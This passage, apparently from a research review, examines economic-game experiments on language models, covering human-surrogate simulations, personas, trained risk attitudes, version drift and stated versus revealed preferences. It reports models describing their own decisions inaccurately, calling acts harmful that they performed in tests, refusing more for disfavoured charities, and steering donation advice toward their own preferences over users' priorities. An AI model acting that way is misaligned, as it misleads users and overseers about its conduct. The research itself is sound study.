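| Lattice, same neighbors throughout | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular, same neighbors throughout | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, new neighbors every round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular, new neighbors every round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

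Llama 4's players differed from one another much less than people did in three of the four conditions. They also responded differently than people did to what their neighbors had done in the previous round. That difference matters when the simulation is used to test a policy. For example, adding a few committed cooperators would raise cooperation among players who imitate their neighbors but not among players who ignore them, even if both groups had the same average cooperation beforehand.

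Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought the simulation closer to people in some respects. In the irregular network with fixed neighbors, the correlation between the simulated and human trends rose from 0.62 to 0.74. But the remaining players still followed the wrong rule, so the better fit at the group level did not mean the model's decisions had become more human.

### When can model data count as evidence about people?

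Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, propose standards that depend on how researchers will use the data. They accept simulations without statistical guarantees for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a design or choosing which hypothesis to test on people. They do not consider a model's match with people in a related study enough to justify using it to confirm a hypothesis.

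In a replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who relied on such a model would confirm many real effects along with many that human data do not support.

For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct a larger set of simulated answers. In its simplest form, the estimate is

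average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 dictators, who give $46 on average. In a sample of 200 real people, the average gift is $18 less than the model predicted for those same people, so the calibrated estimate is $28. This correction removes the model's bias only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population in question. If they are all students, the estimate applies only to students.

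The simulated answers improve precision only if they predict differences between people. If human gifts have a standard deviation of $25, the average of 200 people has a standard error of about $1.77. If the model predicts individual gifts well enough that its errors have a standard deviation of $15, the standard error of the calibrated estimate falls to about $1.10. But if the model always answers $50, its errors vary exactly as much as the gifts, and the calibrated estimate is identical to the average of the 200 people, even with 10,000 simulated answers.

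*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from simulated data as from human data. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some saw a label with an AI system's verdict. The researchers gave three models the headline, any label and a description of each participant, then ran the same statistical analysis on both the human and the simulated data.

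| Rater | Share of variation explained by the label | Gap between headlines favoring one's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | About 0 |

The labels affected all three models' responses, but Llama's effect was more than 50 times as large as the human one, and Llama did not reproduce the political gap at all. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on both measures, so a model can match people well on at least this task. The two much smaller models show that matching the direction of a human effect is little evidence of matching its size.

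An effect may look inflated partly because the answers vary too little, since the share of variation it explains depends on how much answers vary for other reasons. Suppose half the raters see a label that raises their ratings by half a point. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the label explains about 1 percent of the variation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same shift explains 20 percent. Researchers should therefore also compare the shift in points.

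### Does a study of the model itself need people?

Studies that use a model as a surrogate for people need a human baseline, but studies of the model itself often don't. The finding that a model gives away 46 percent in a specified set of dictator games is complete without human data. But calling the model generous implies a standard, which doesn't have to be human.

A model can also be compared with the choice that earns the most. This works well for tasks like Li and colleagues' betting game, where o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to a strategy for maximizing expected utility. In games with other players, the most profitable choice depends on who those players are. The textbook proposer in the ultimatum game offers almost nothing, but offering $1 out of $100 to the MobLab players would earn less than $20 on average, because fewer than a fifth of them would accept. GPT-4 always offered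 half, which looks fair but was also profitable. It would have earned $45.98 against those players, compared with $33.51 for human proposers.

Data on how people treat each other may not be enough to calculate that benchmark for an AI agent. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in five games, including the ultimatum game, people made choices that lowered payoffs when an AI was deciding for the other side. A model negotiating with people may therefore need to make a different offer from the one that works best between humans.

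Random play is useful for checking whether a measure can distinguish a model's choices from random ones. Wang and colleagues simulated players who divided their budgets at random. These players scored significantly lower on consistency than all four models, so the models' high scores were not an artifact of an easy test. Random play is a poor standard for average generosity, because a player who picks any gift from $0 to $100 with equal probability gives $50 on average, the same as GPT-4o.

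Other models are a natural baseline for a company choosing between products. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares five families of chatbots in this way. Such a comparison avoids the need to find suitable people, since every model can receive the same prompt under the same conditions. But it only ranks the models, so even the best one may give away too much of a customer's money.

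For a model that acts on someone's behalf, the most relevant standard is what that person wants. Economists call this person the principal. Mei and colleagues estimated which goal best fit each player's choices, using the formula

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A player with b = 1 cares only about its own payoff, and one with b = 0 cares only about its partner's. Over all the games, the best fit was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people, so the models look nearly human. But a company that wants its agent to bargain only for the company needs b = 1, whatever the human figure is. A charity might want a much lower value. The best fit also depends on the game. It was 1 in the ultimatum game alone, which suggests that the company should measure b in a task that resembles the agent's work. The company could also ask its own managers to make the same decisions and count how often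 the model agrees with them.

### People who answer with a model's help

Researchers who do need human data have a newer problem because people recruited online can now ask a language model for their answers. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compares spotting such answers to Turing's imitation game. In an experiment on models, these answers make the human baseline look more like the models. If people would give $28 on average but a fifth of them submit a chatbot's answer of $50, the average rises to $32.40 and the measured gap between people and the chatbot shrinks from $22 to $17.60.

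Experimenters can avoid most of this by running sessions in person, where they can see what participants are using. Data collected before chatbots became popular in late 2022 are also safe from it, but older published results are more likely to be in the models' training data.

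## Whose disposition is being measured?

In a human experiment, the person who reads the instructions is also the person whose preferences are measured. With a language model, a name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to several things, and the claim that GPT-4o is generous may be true of one and false of another.

The most basic candidate is the set of trained weights, the parameters that every copy of the model shares. Post-training shapes the weights to produce a helpful assistant character whenever the prompt assigns no other role. A prompt can replace the assistant with a persona, such as a lawyer or a miser. A company that deploys a model also adds standing instructions, a memory of earlier steps, and tools such as a browser or a payment account, and the whole agent then does the negotiating or buying.

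Suppose an experimenter runs a $100 dictator game on one set of weights. With no further instructions, the model gives $50. When told to play a ruthless negotiator, it gives $10. In a shopping product that instructs it to protect the customer's money, it gives $20.

| Subject | What the results support | What would test the claim further |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It gives half when nobody assigns it a role | Other stakes, recipients and wordings, still without a role |
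| Persona | This model's version of a ruthless negotiator gives a tenth | Other descriptions of the same character |
| Whole agent | The shopping product gives a fifth | Decisions in the product's ordinary work |
| Weights | They produce gifts from $10 to $50, depending on the instructions | Many more roles, and a search for what stays the same across them |

The claim that "the model gives half" would be correct only about the assistant persona. To call the weights generous, the experimenter would need to find a pattern that holds across roles, such as every persona giving more than real people in that role do.

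Studies that use a model as a surrogate for human participants also face the question of whom it represents. Liang describes three views: one typical person, a whole population, or a collection of identities that prompts can bring out. The choice determines whether researchers should interpret a spread of answers as variation within one person or as differences between people.

### What a persona changes

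Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas that specified a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, and compared each with a prompt that had no persona. In the budget tasks, none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the consistency score (CCEI). In the sharing and risk games, 100 of 280 comparisons (35.7 percent) showed a significant change.

These results are compatible because the CCEI does not measure changes in attitude. The zero shows that personas did not make the models less coherent, but the personas could still have changed the models' attitudes to risk or sharing.

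The effect also depended on the game. Personas changed 12.5 percent of the comparisons in the public goods game and 51.8 percent of those for responders in the ultimatum game. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, cited by Liang, a chatbot playing a mathematician would accept as little as $1 out of $100, while one playing a legislator usually demanded $50. A single minimum acceptable offer for that chatbot would be meaningless unless the role was also stated.

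Occupations changed 48.3 percent of comparisons, while the other traits changed 26.3 percent. But the occupational prompts listed each job's tasks, whereas a gender persona could be as short as "a male decision maker." Some of the difference may come from the extra text. Equally detailed descriptions of age or education would make the comparison fairer.

Giving a model a persona also doesn't reliably make it answer like the people the persona names. Wang and colleagues cite research in which male and female personas both shifted a model's answers in the same direction, compared with its answers without a persona. An experimenter who tested only the female persona might attribute the shift to gender when the cause was using any persona. They also cite research that found personas resemble outsiders' descriptions of a group more than its members' own answers, probably because writers seldom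 state their identity, so most training text that mentions a group comes from outsiders.

Wang and colleagues advise experimenters to leave personas out unless the research question requires them. That is sensible for comparing studies, but an experiment without a persona still measures a character, the assistant, whose behavior post-training has shaped.

### An attitude installed by training

Buchanan and Foster call the risk attitudes they measured "innate," yet they also replaced one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B toward two attitudes of their choosing, one almost risk-neutral (β = 0.0001) and one more cautious (β = 0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log odds that a chooser with the target attitude should have:

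ln(P(A)/P(B)) = κ × (V_A − V_B)

Here V is the value of a portfolio under the target β, and the scale κ sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the model's log odds closer to these targets, with further terms to discourage biases such as favoring the first option.

On new portfolio pairs, the estimates of β came close to both targets. The table applies the published estimates to a choice between a portfolio that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. It leaves out any effect of position.

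| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | β | κ | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.009 | 0.039 | 47% |
| Trained toward 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 99% |
| Trained toward 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.719 | 67% |

Even the "more cautious" target was less cautious than the released model. Training also made the choices much more consistent. The released model's κ was so small that its answers would look almost random, with only a slight lean toward the safer portfolio.

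"Default" would be a better word than "innate" for the original attitude. The models in the study had already been post-trained, so the measurements cannot show what attitude, if any, pretraining alone produced. Comparing the released models with versions that had only been pretrained would help answer that. Buchanan and Foster themselves describe what they recover as the default preference a model brings before it reasons.

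Training toward the 0.0045 target took less than an hour, but that does not make the original attitude any less real. Because training changed the attitude, however, it cannot be treated as a fixed property of "Llama." The researchers saved each new attitude as an adapter, a small set of additional weights that attaches to the original ones, so two systems that share nearly all their parameters can choose very differently.

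It is less clear how far the new attitudes extend, because the test used the same kind of portfolio menu as the training. A model that learned a rule for those menus would pass the test even if its advice about a mortgage or a medical treatment had not changed.

### Does reasoning make a model selfish?

Many models can either answer at once or reason at length first, and two studies reached different conclusions about how reasoning affects cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often free-rode on others' contributions. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found no average difference in cooperation.

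| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four conventional models and three OpenAI reasoning models, one of them at three reasoning settings | 41 open models from 12 families |
| Games | A public goods game in which players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments | Six games about coordination, shared resources and public goods |
| Comparison | Reasoning models against different conventional models | Reasoning and ordinary versions, including some from the same family, adjusted for size and mathematical ability |
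| Repetition | Five runs per model, but only one for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting | 50 simulations per model in each game's standard version |

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played together for 15 rounds, each with 20 tokens per round. The conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69 percent of its decisions. o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens on average and free-rode in 51 percent.

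The gap is large, but reasoning is not the only possible explanation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the conventional models in much of their training. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is o3-mini, which ran at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its rate of free-riding went from 7 percent to zero to 30 percent. The high-setting results come from a single group of seven copies that could react to one another, so the jump to 30 percent is uncertain.

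Kumar and colleagues scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the Nash equilibrium. After their adjustments, reasoning versions scored 0.021 higher, or slightly more selfish, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.110. That interval is too wide to show that reasoning makes no difference. Its upper end is almost twice as large as the effect of a tenfold difference in model size, which moved play 0.058 toward the group's best outcome. The estimate also averages over six games, so more free-riding in one could offset more cooperation in another.

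Their test of prompted reasoning is more precise. Asking a model to reason step by step changed its score by only 0.003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.008. This comparison holds the weights fixed, but prompting a model to reason is not the same as training it to reason.

Together, the studies support a claim about o1-mini and o1-preview in one game better than a claim about reasoning models in general. A stronger test would run the same weights with built-in reasoning on and off, in many groups. If cooperation differed between the two modes, the model would have no single level of cooperation, and a report would have to state which mode was used.

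### Which version, and when

A company can replace a model's weights and keep the brand name, so a claim such as "GPT is risk-averse" may hold for only some versions. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, GPT-4.1 was risk-averse, but GPT-5.6 was effectively risk-neutral.

The smaller OpenAI models moved toward risk neutrality less directly. The certainty equivalent of the "mini" models rose from 7.23 (risk-averse) to 10.02 (slightly risk-seeking) in one generation. The "nano" models became more risk-averse over several generations, falling from 8.97 to 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Someone extrapolating from two versions of a small model could easily have predicted the wrong direction.

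Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In every family except GLM, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often. A scenario's details shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 test conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but shifted the choices of the newer GPT and Gemini models in only one.

Anthropic's Opus models did not follow this trend. Claude Opus 5 remained cautious and sensitive to the scenario, and answered all 17,750 calls. On the same prompts, Opus 5.5 refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself. The refusals came with a safety-filter code but no reason. If the filter stopped the answers, the change between versions may be partly due to the service around the model, and the refusal rate is weak evidence of what the model would have chosen without the filter.

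Even a version number can be too vague to identify a model. Wang and colleagues tested the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, while Buchanan and Foster tested the August 2024 release. Buchanan and Foster also accessed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through an identifier ending in "latest," so anyone who reruns their code may get a different model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list dated identifiers where they exist and state that they ran the games between January 1 and March 10, 2025. These details let a reader tell whether a later result contradicts theirs or describes another model.

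### Does a model have preferences of its own?

Naming the version and the role doesn't establish whether the choices express a preference of the model's own. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish an AI system's own attitude to risk, if it has one, from an attitude it adopts because it expects its users to have it. They asked models to choose for themselves, for a person and for another AI system. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens for itself, 7.76 for a person and 9.18 for another AI, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases. Kimi's choices evidently depend on the recipient. But "yourself" is also a role that the prompt assigns, so the 9.60 figure is not necessarily closer than the other two to any preference of Kimi's own.

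*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Its example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On this account, a generous answer in an economics experiment belongs to the character, and another character, generous or selfish, might have answered the same prompt.

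Some of Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning fits this description. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, the model treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and filled in a default, which changed with the stakes. When a scenario supplied a decision maker and a purpose, the model no longer needed the default.

The strongest objection to the role-play account is that a model, unlike an actor, has no behavior outside its roles. If training makes one character appear in nearly every conversation, and that character divides money the same way each time, its behavior is just as predictable when we call it a role. This behavior is a disposition of the trained system under ordinary conditions, even if an unusual prompt can produce another character.

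The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. Interpretationists therefore do not look for a preference behind the behavior, and by their standard Buchanan and Foster have good evidence for preferences about portfolios. Their formula, with one β and one κ per model, accounts for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the seven open models' log odds.

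Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known objection. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would behave intelligently just by looking up replies, so he concluded that whether a system is intelligent also depends on how it produces its behavior. Liang raises a related practical worry that nothing guarantees a language model's choices in one task constrain its choices in another, whereas an economic theory's logic constrains its predictions in new situations. An interpretationist can answer by attributing the preference only where it predicts the model's choices, though for some models that may be little more than one format of one task.

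On a deflationary view, the output only continues the prompt, so there is nothing to interpret. This view draws on arguments like the one in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as combining pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. If that is all a model does, "$50" is a likely continuation of a text about sharing, and it is a mistake to ask whose generosity it shows. This view would predict the large effects of personas and wording.

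But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Buchanan and Foster's three versions of Llama can choose the riskier option from the same portfolio menu at very different rates, so the difference must lie in the weights. If the weights map prompts to continuations regularly across a stated range of situations, the model has a disposition, even if, as a deflationist could say, the weights store only that mapping and the model wants nothing. The disposition can still cost a customer money.

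## Do choices in a game predict what the model does elsewhere?

A model that gives away half the money in a dictator game may or may not be generous with a customer's budget. A disposition such as generosity extends to untested situations, so the most direct test is to predict how the model will behave in a new situation and check whether it does. Psychologists call the accuracy of such predictions predictive validity.

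Economists have had the same dispute about people. Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory games may exaggerate how generous people are elsewhere, partly because subjects know a researcher is watching. Colin Camerer replied that laboratory and field results usually agree when the laboratory task closely matches the situation outside.

Results from a game can predict how models rank in another setting without predicting how much each one gives there, and vice versa. Suppose three models give away 50, 48 and 46 percent in a dictator game. If they concede 20, 18 and 16 percent of a budget in negotiations, the game results predict their order perfectly but overestimate each concession by 30 percentage points. If they concede 47, 48 and 49 percent, the results predict each concession to within 3 points but reverse the order. Asking a model how much it would concede is a different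 test, because the model may describe itself badly even if its behavior is consistent.

### One belief behind many answers

Some of the best evidence of consistency within a single model concerns beliefs rather than preferences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked 16 questions about every case. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

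The researchers assumed that one number, z, lies behind all the answers to a case. It represents the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no decisions, they used the formula

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

Here a and b depend on the question but not on the case. The researchers estimated z from the answers to some questions and used it to predict the rest of the answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers.

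A harder test varied the description of the decision. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 33 percent, another said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet at two-to-one odds. In all three, a rational chooser should act when the probability z is above one-third, because 2z is then greater than 1 − z. A formula fitted without one of the descriptions, or without one of the subject areas, still predicted the most capable models' choices well, but it predicted weaker models' choices much less well.

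These predictions only link answers to closely related questions, though. All 16 questions concern the same patient, player or experiment, so the answers should agree if the model weighs the evidence the same way each time. Several of the prompts also state how serious each error is. Those prompts test whether a model acts on its belief under preferences supplied in the prompt, not whether it has preferences of its own that carry over to other tasks.

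### From one-shot choices to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences carry over. The researchers gave three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, 15 one-shot choice tasks. Ten were established measures of concern for others, equality or the environment, and the researchers designed the other five.

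The same models then played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. The first was a public goods game. In the second, players had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a loss. In the third, they used a shared resource that could run out. Choices in every game affected the players' money and an environmental score.

To compare the tasks with the games, the researchers described both with one utility function:

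U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental score

The weights m, q and e measure the importance of money, equality and the environment. The altruism weight, a, is 0 for a player who ignores the partner's payoff and 0.5 for one who values both players' payoffs equally. The researchers estimated these weights together with weights for short-sighted planning, repeated actions and random slips, so that a mistake would not automatically count as selfishness.

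Without a persona, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the one-shot tasks and close to 0 in every game. This difference can reverse a choice. Suppose a model can take 10 tokens and leave its partner none, or take 6 and leave the partner 8. If only the two payoffs matter, a model with a weight of 0.5 takes 6 tokens and a model with a weight of 0 takes 10. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the one-shot tasks.

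Poor planning cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than their one-shot answers implied. The cause is still unclear. The models may treat a one-shot allocation task as a test of generosity but calculate more when a game spells out the partner's strategy.

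Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust such instruments because people's scores predict what they do when real money is at stake, but that this evidence does not extend to models.

Predicting choices in one game from choices in another worked better. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, fitted the weights in one game, and used the same weights to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as a forecast that assumed the model would pursue its persona's stated priorities perfectly.

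But the persona instructions were the same in both games, so much of the consistency came from the prompt. The result is better evidence that models follow such instructions similarly across games than that the default assistant has stable preferences. The effects of the instructions also varied between games. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Each game had only one wording, so some of these differences may come from how the games were described.

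### What models say about their own choices

Asking a model about its preferences would take less work than running any of these tasks. Economists call the answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed ones. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in medical diagnosis. It tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

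For each case, a model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then estimated how much weight the model must give each kind of error for its choices to make sense.

Leaving deferral aside, a doctor who wants to minimize expected cost should diagnose the condition when its probability is above

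1 / (1 + cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for diagnosis should be 20 percent, rather than the 50 percent that applies when the two errors are equally bad. If a model's answers rate a missed case as four times as bad, but it diagnoses only above 50 percent, that rating is not an accurate description of how it makes diagnoses.

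All the models described the costs behind their own decisions poorly and had trouble adopting costs that the prompt specified. Their revealed preferences described their later decisions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Estimates of revealed preferences depend on the probabilities that the model reports, but the results changed little when the researchers elicited those probabilities in other ways. All four versions were old by late 2026, so the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences in current models is unknown.

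Asking a model about a single act can also mislead us about whether it would carry out that act. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an act harmful when asked, even though it had carried out that act in a test.

Sometimes, however, a model's stated preferences predict its behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which entity they preferred in every pairing of 72 that people could donate to. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the amounts had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 with their preferences.

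These figures are high partly because the questions are so similar. A model may treat "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" as almost the same question, especially since the second prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. In a more demanding version of the study, Slama and colleagues asked for advice on behalf of simulated users whose priorities agreed or conflicted with the model's preferences. All five models still gave advice that reflected their own preferences.

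The models also refused more often when a donation question involved less preferred entities. The researchers resubmitted each question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for less preferred entities, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user who sees a refusal would not know that the model would have answered if the question had involved another charity.

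The link weakened when the models had a task to perform. In one experiment, they answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. Two models were more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. For the model with the strongest positive link, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent between its least and most preferred entities.

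Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or breaking into practice computer systems. They tested only ten entities per model on these tasks, five liked and five disliked, and acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study shows little about preferences that a model might pursue after deliberation.

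### Offering a model something it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested more directly whether a preferred outcome makes a model work better. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of 60 giant pandas or of 1,000 people from a certain country. Other outcomes concerned members of different religions or proposed government policies.

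The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for every outcome, so that a larger difference between two utilities meant a more predictable choice. The estimates predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back, and no model fell below 88.9 percent in any of the four subject areas. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models valued more lives over fewer, elephants over cockroaches, and people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe. The models' developers presumably never intended the last of these preferences.

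The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two pieces was better, seeing every pair in both orders but not the promised outcomes. The researchers collected 8,400 pairs and left ties out of the win rates.

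| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the model a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plea for effort that stressed the importance of the competition improved the work in 25.

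The response to the plea showed that the models had room to improve and that the judges could recognize better work, which rules out some simple explanations for the failure of the rewards. Reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer with the plea and proposed more concrete remedies, but they were less than 2 words longer with a preferred reward.

Small rewards do not explain this result either. The win rate did not rise with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not raise it above the rate in a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason first did not help on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

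The result does not rule out small effects. The interval for all tasks together extends to 53.6 percent, and the one for grant summaries to 58.3 percent. Judges who compare whole essays would probably miss an effect as small as the one in the reading test by Slama and colleagues. The sponsor also did not exist, and the models may have disregarded the promise, as they seem to have done with other pay offered only in words.

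When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse work than when the prompt named no outcome, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. So what the sponsor would fund could affect the quality of the work. The researchers chose these causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, without regard to each model's ranking. The drop may come from a trained reluctance to assist with harm, or from a real preference that can only discourage effort.

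In the main comparison, by contrast, most of the less preferred outcomes were still good, because every outcome in three of the four subject areas involved saving lives. A model may care whether a cause is good or harmful without working harder for one good cause than for another.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings are not evidence of desires that drive behavior, and that troubling preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is fair if a desire must make a model try harder. The second needs more care, because a preference can do harm without affecting effort. The donation advice suggests that a model that ranks nationalities could apply that ranking when someone asks where to send aid.

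The two studies are compatible if preferences mainly affect what a model selects. Giving advice is a selection, and models were also selecting when they responded to stated payoffs in Malenfant's experiment and to good causes in the one by Betley and colleagues. To write a better essay for a prize, a model must also connect the prize to the quality of every sentence it writes. Testing this explanation would require offering one set of models the same outcomes both as options to select and as rewards for better work, which no experiment has yet done.

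### Can games pick out good teammates?

A company choosing between models may care more about which will do best than about how any one of them behaves. Kumar and colleagues tested whether economic games can help with that choice. They had 41 open-weight models play six games and then work in teams on scientific reports.

Four teams worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write the report. Each team consisted of two or three copies of one language model with different roles, and a team could ask an earlier team to redo its work. The teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for every token they read or wrote. If the money ran out, the report stayed incomplete.

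The data were artificial, so the researchers knew the correct findings. They ran 17,388 simulations across 3,473 combinations of model, task and settings, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 0 to 1. Accuracy measured whether a report contained the main findings, and completeness measured whether it had all seven required sections. Quality depended on features such as specific numbers, statistical tests and references to other teams' work.

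The next table shows how much each grade changed when a model's average choice in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates hold constant the model's average choices in the other games, its size, whether it was a reasoning version, and its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

| Game | Higher choice means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
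| Weakest link | More effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk | Paying more to prevent a loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Team production | Drawing more from a shared pool to do one's own part | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Shared resource | Taking more for oneself | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
| Shared resource with penalties | Taking more for oneself | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
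| Public goods | Paying more into the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict how well teams perform, and that cooperation is distinct from general ability. Game choices were clearly related to the grades on the models' reports, but not as this conclusion suggests, because no single trait called cooperativeness improves all three grades. In the weakest-link game, where each player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort, models that made more effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that paid more into the group's pool in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

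The estimates for the two shared-resource games are also hard to interpret separately because the games are nearly identical. Taking more appears to raise quality by 0.651 in one game and lower it by 0.520 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Large estimates with opposite signs are typical when two predictors measure almost the same thing. If a model took one standard deviation more in both games, its predicted quality would rise by only 0.131. When the researchers estimated the game choices separately from the grades, the two effects shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

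The team production game had the most consistent results, since models that drew more from the pool did worse on all three grades. But drawing more is not necessarily selfish. Ten players in two teams of five each draw up to 10 units from a pool of 200 and pay for every unit they draw. A team's output is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (d₁/10) × (d₂/10) × … × (d₅/10)

where d₁ to d₅ are its members' draws. If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20.

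If everyone draws 5 units, each team produces about 23, and each player loses 5. If everyone draws 6, the output is about 54 and each player gains 14. If everyone draws 10, the output is 500, but each player gains only 10. A player who draws nothing is free-riding, one who draws 6 is contributing efficiently, and one who draws 10 is wasting resources. A formula that assumes a straight-line effect cannot separate free-riding from thrift. The negative result may well reflect waste, which would also use up the budget for a report.

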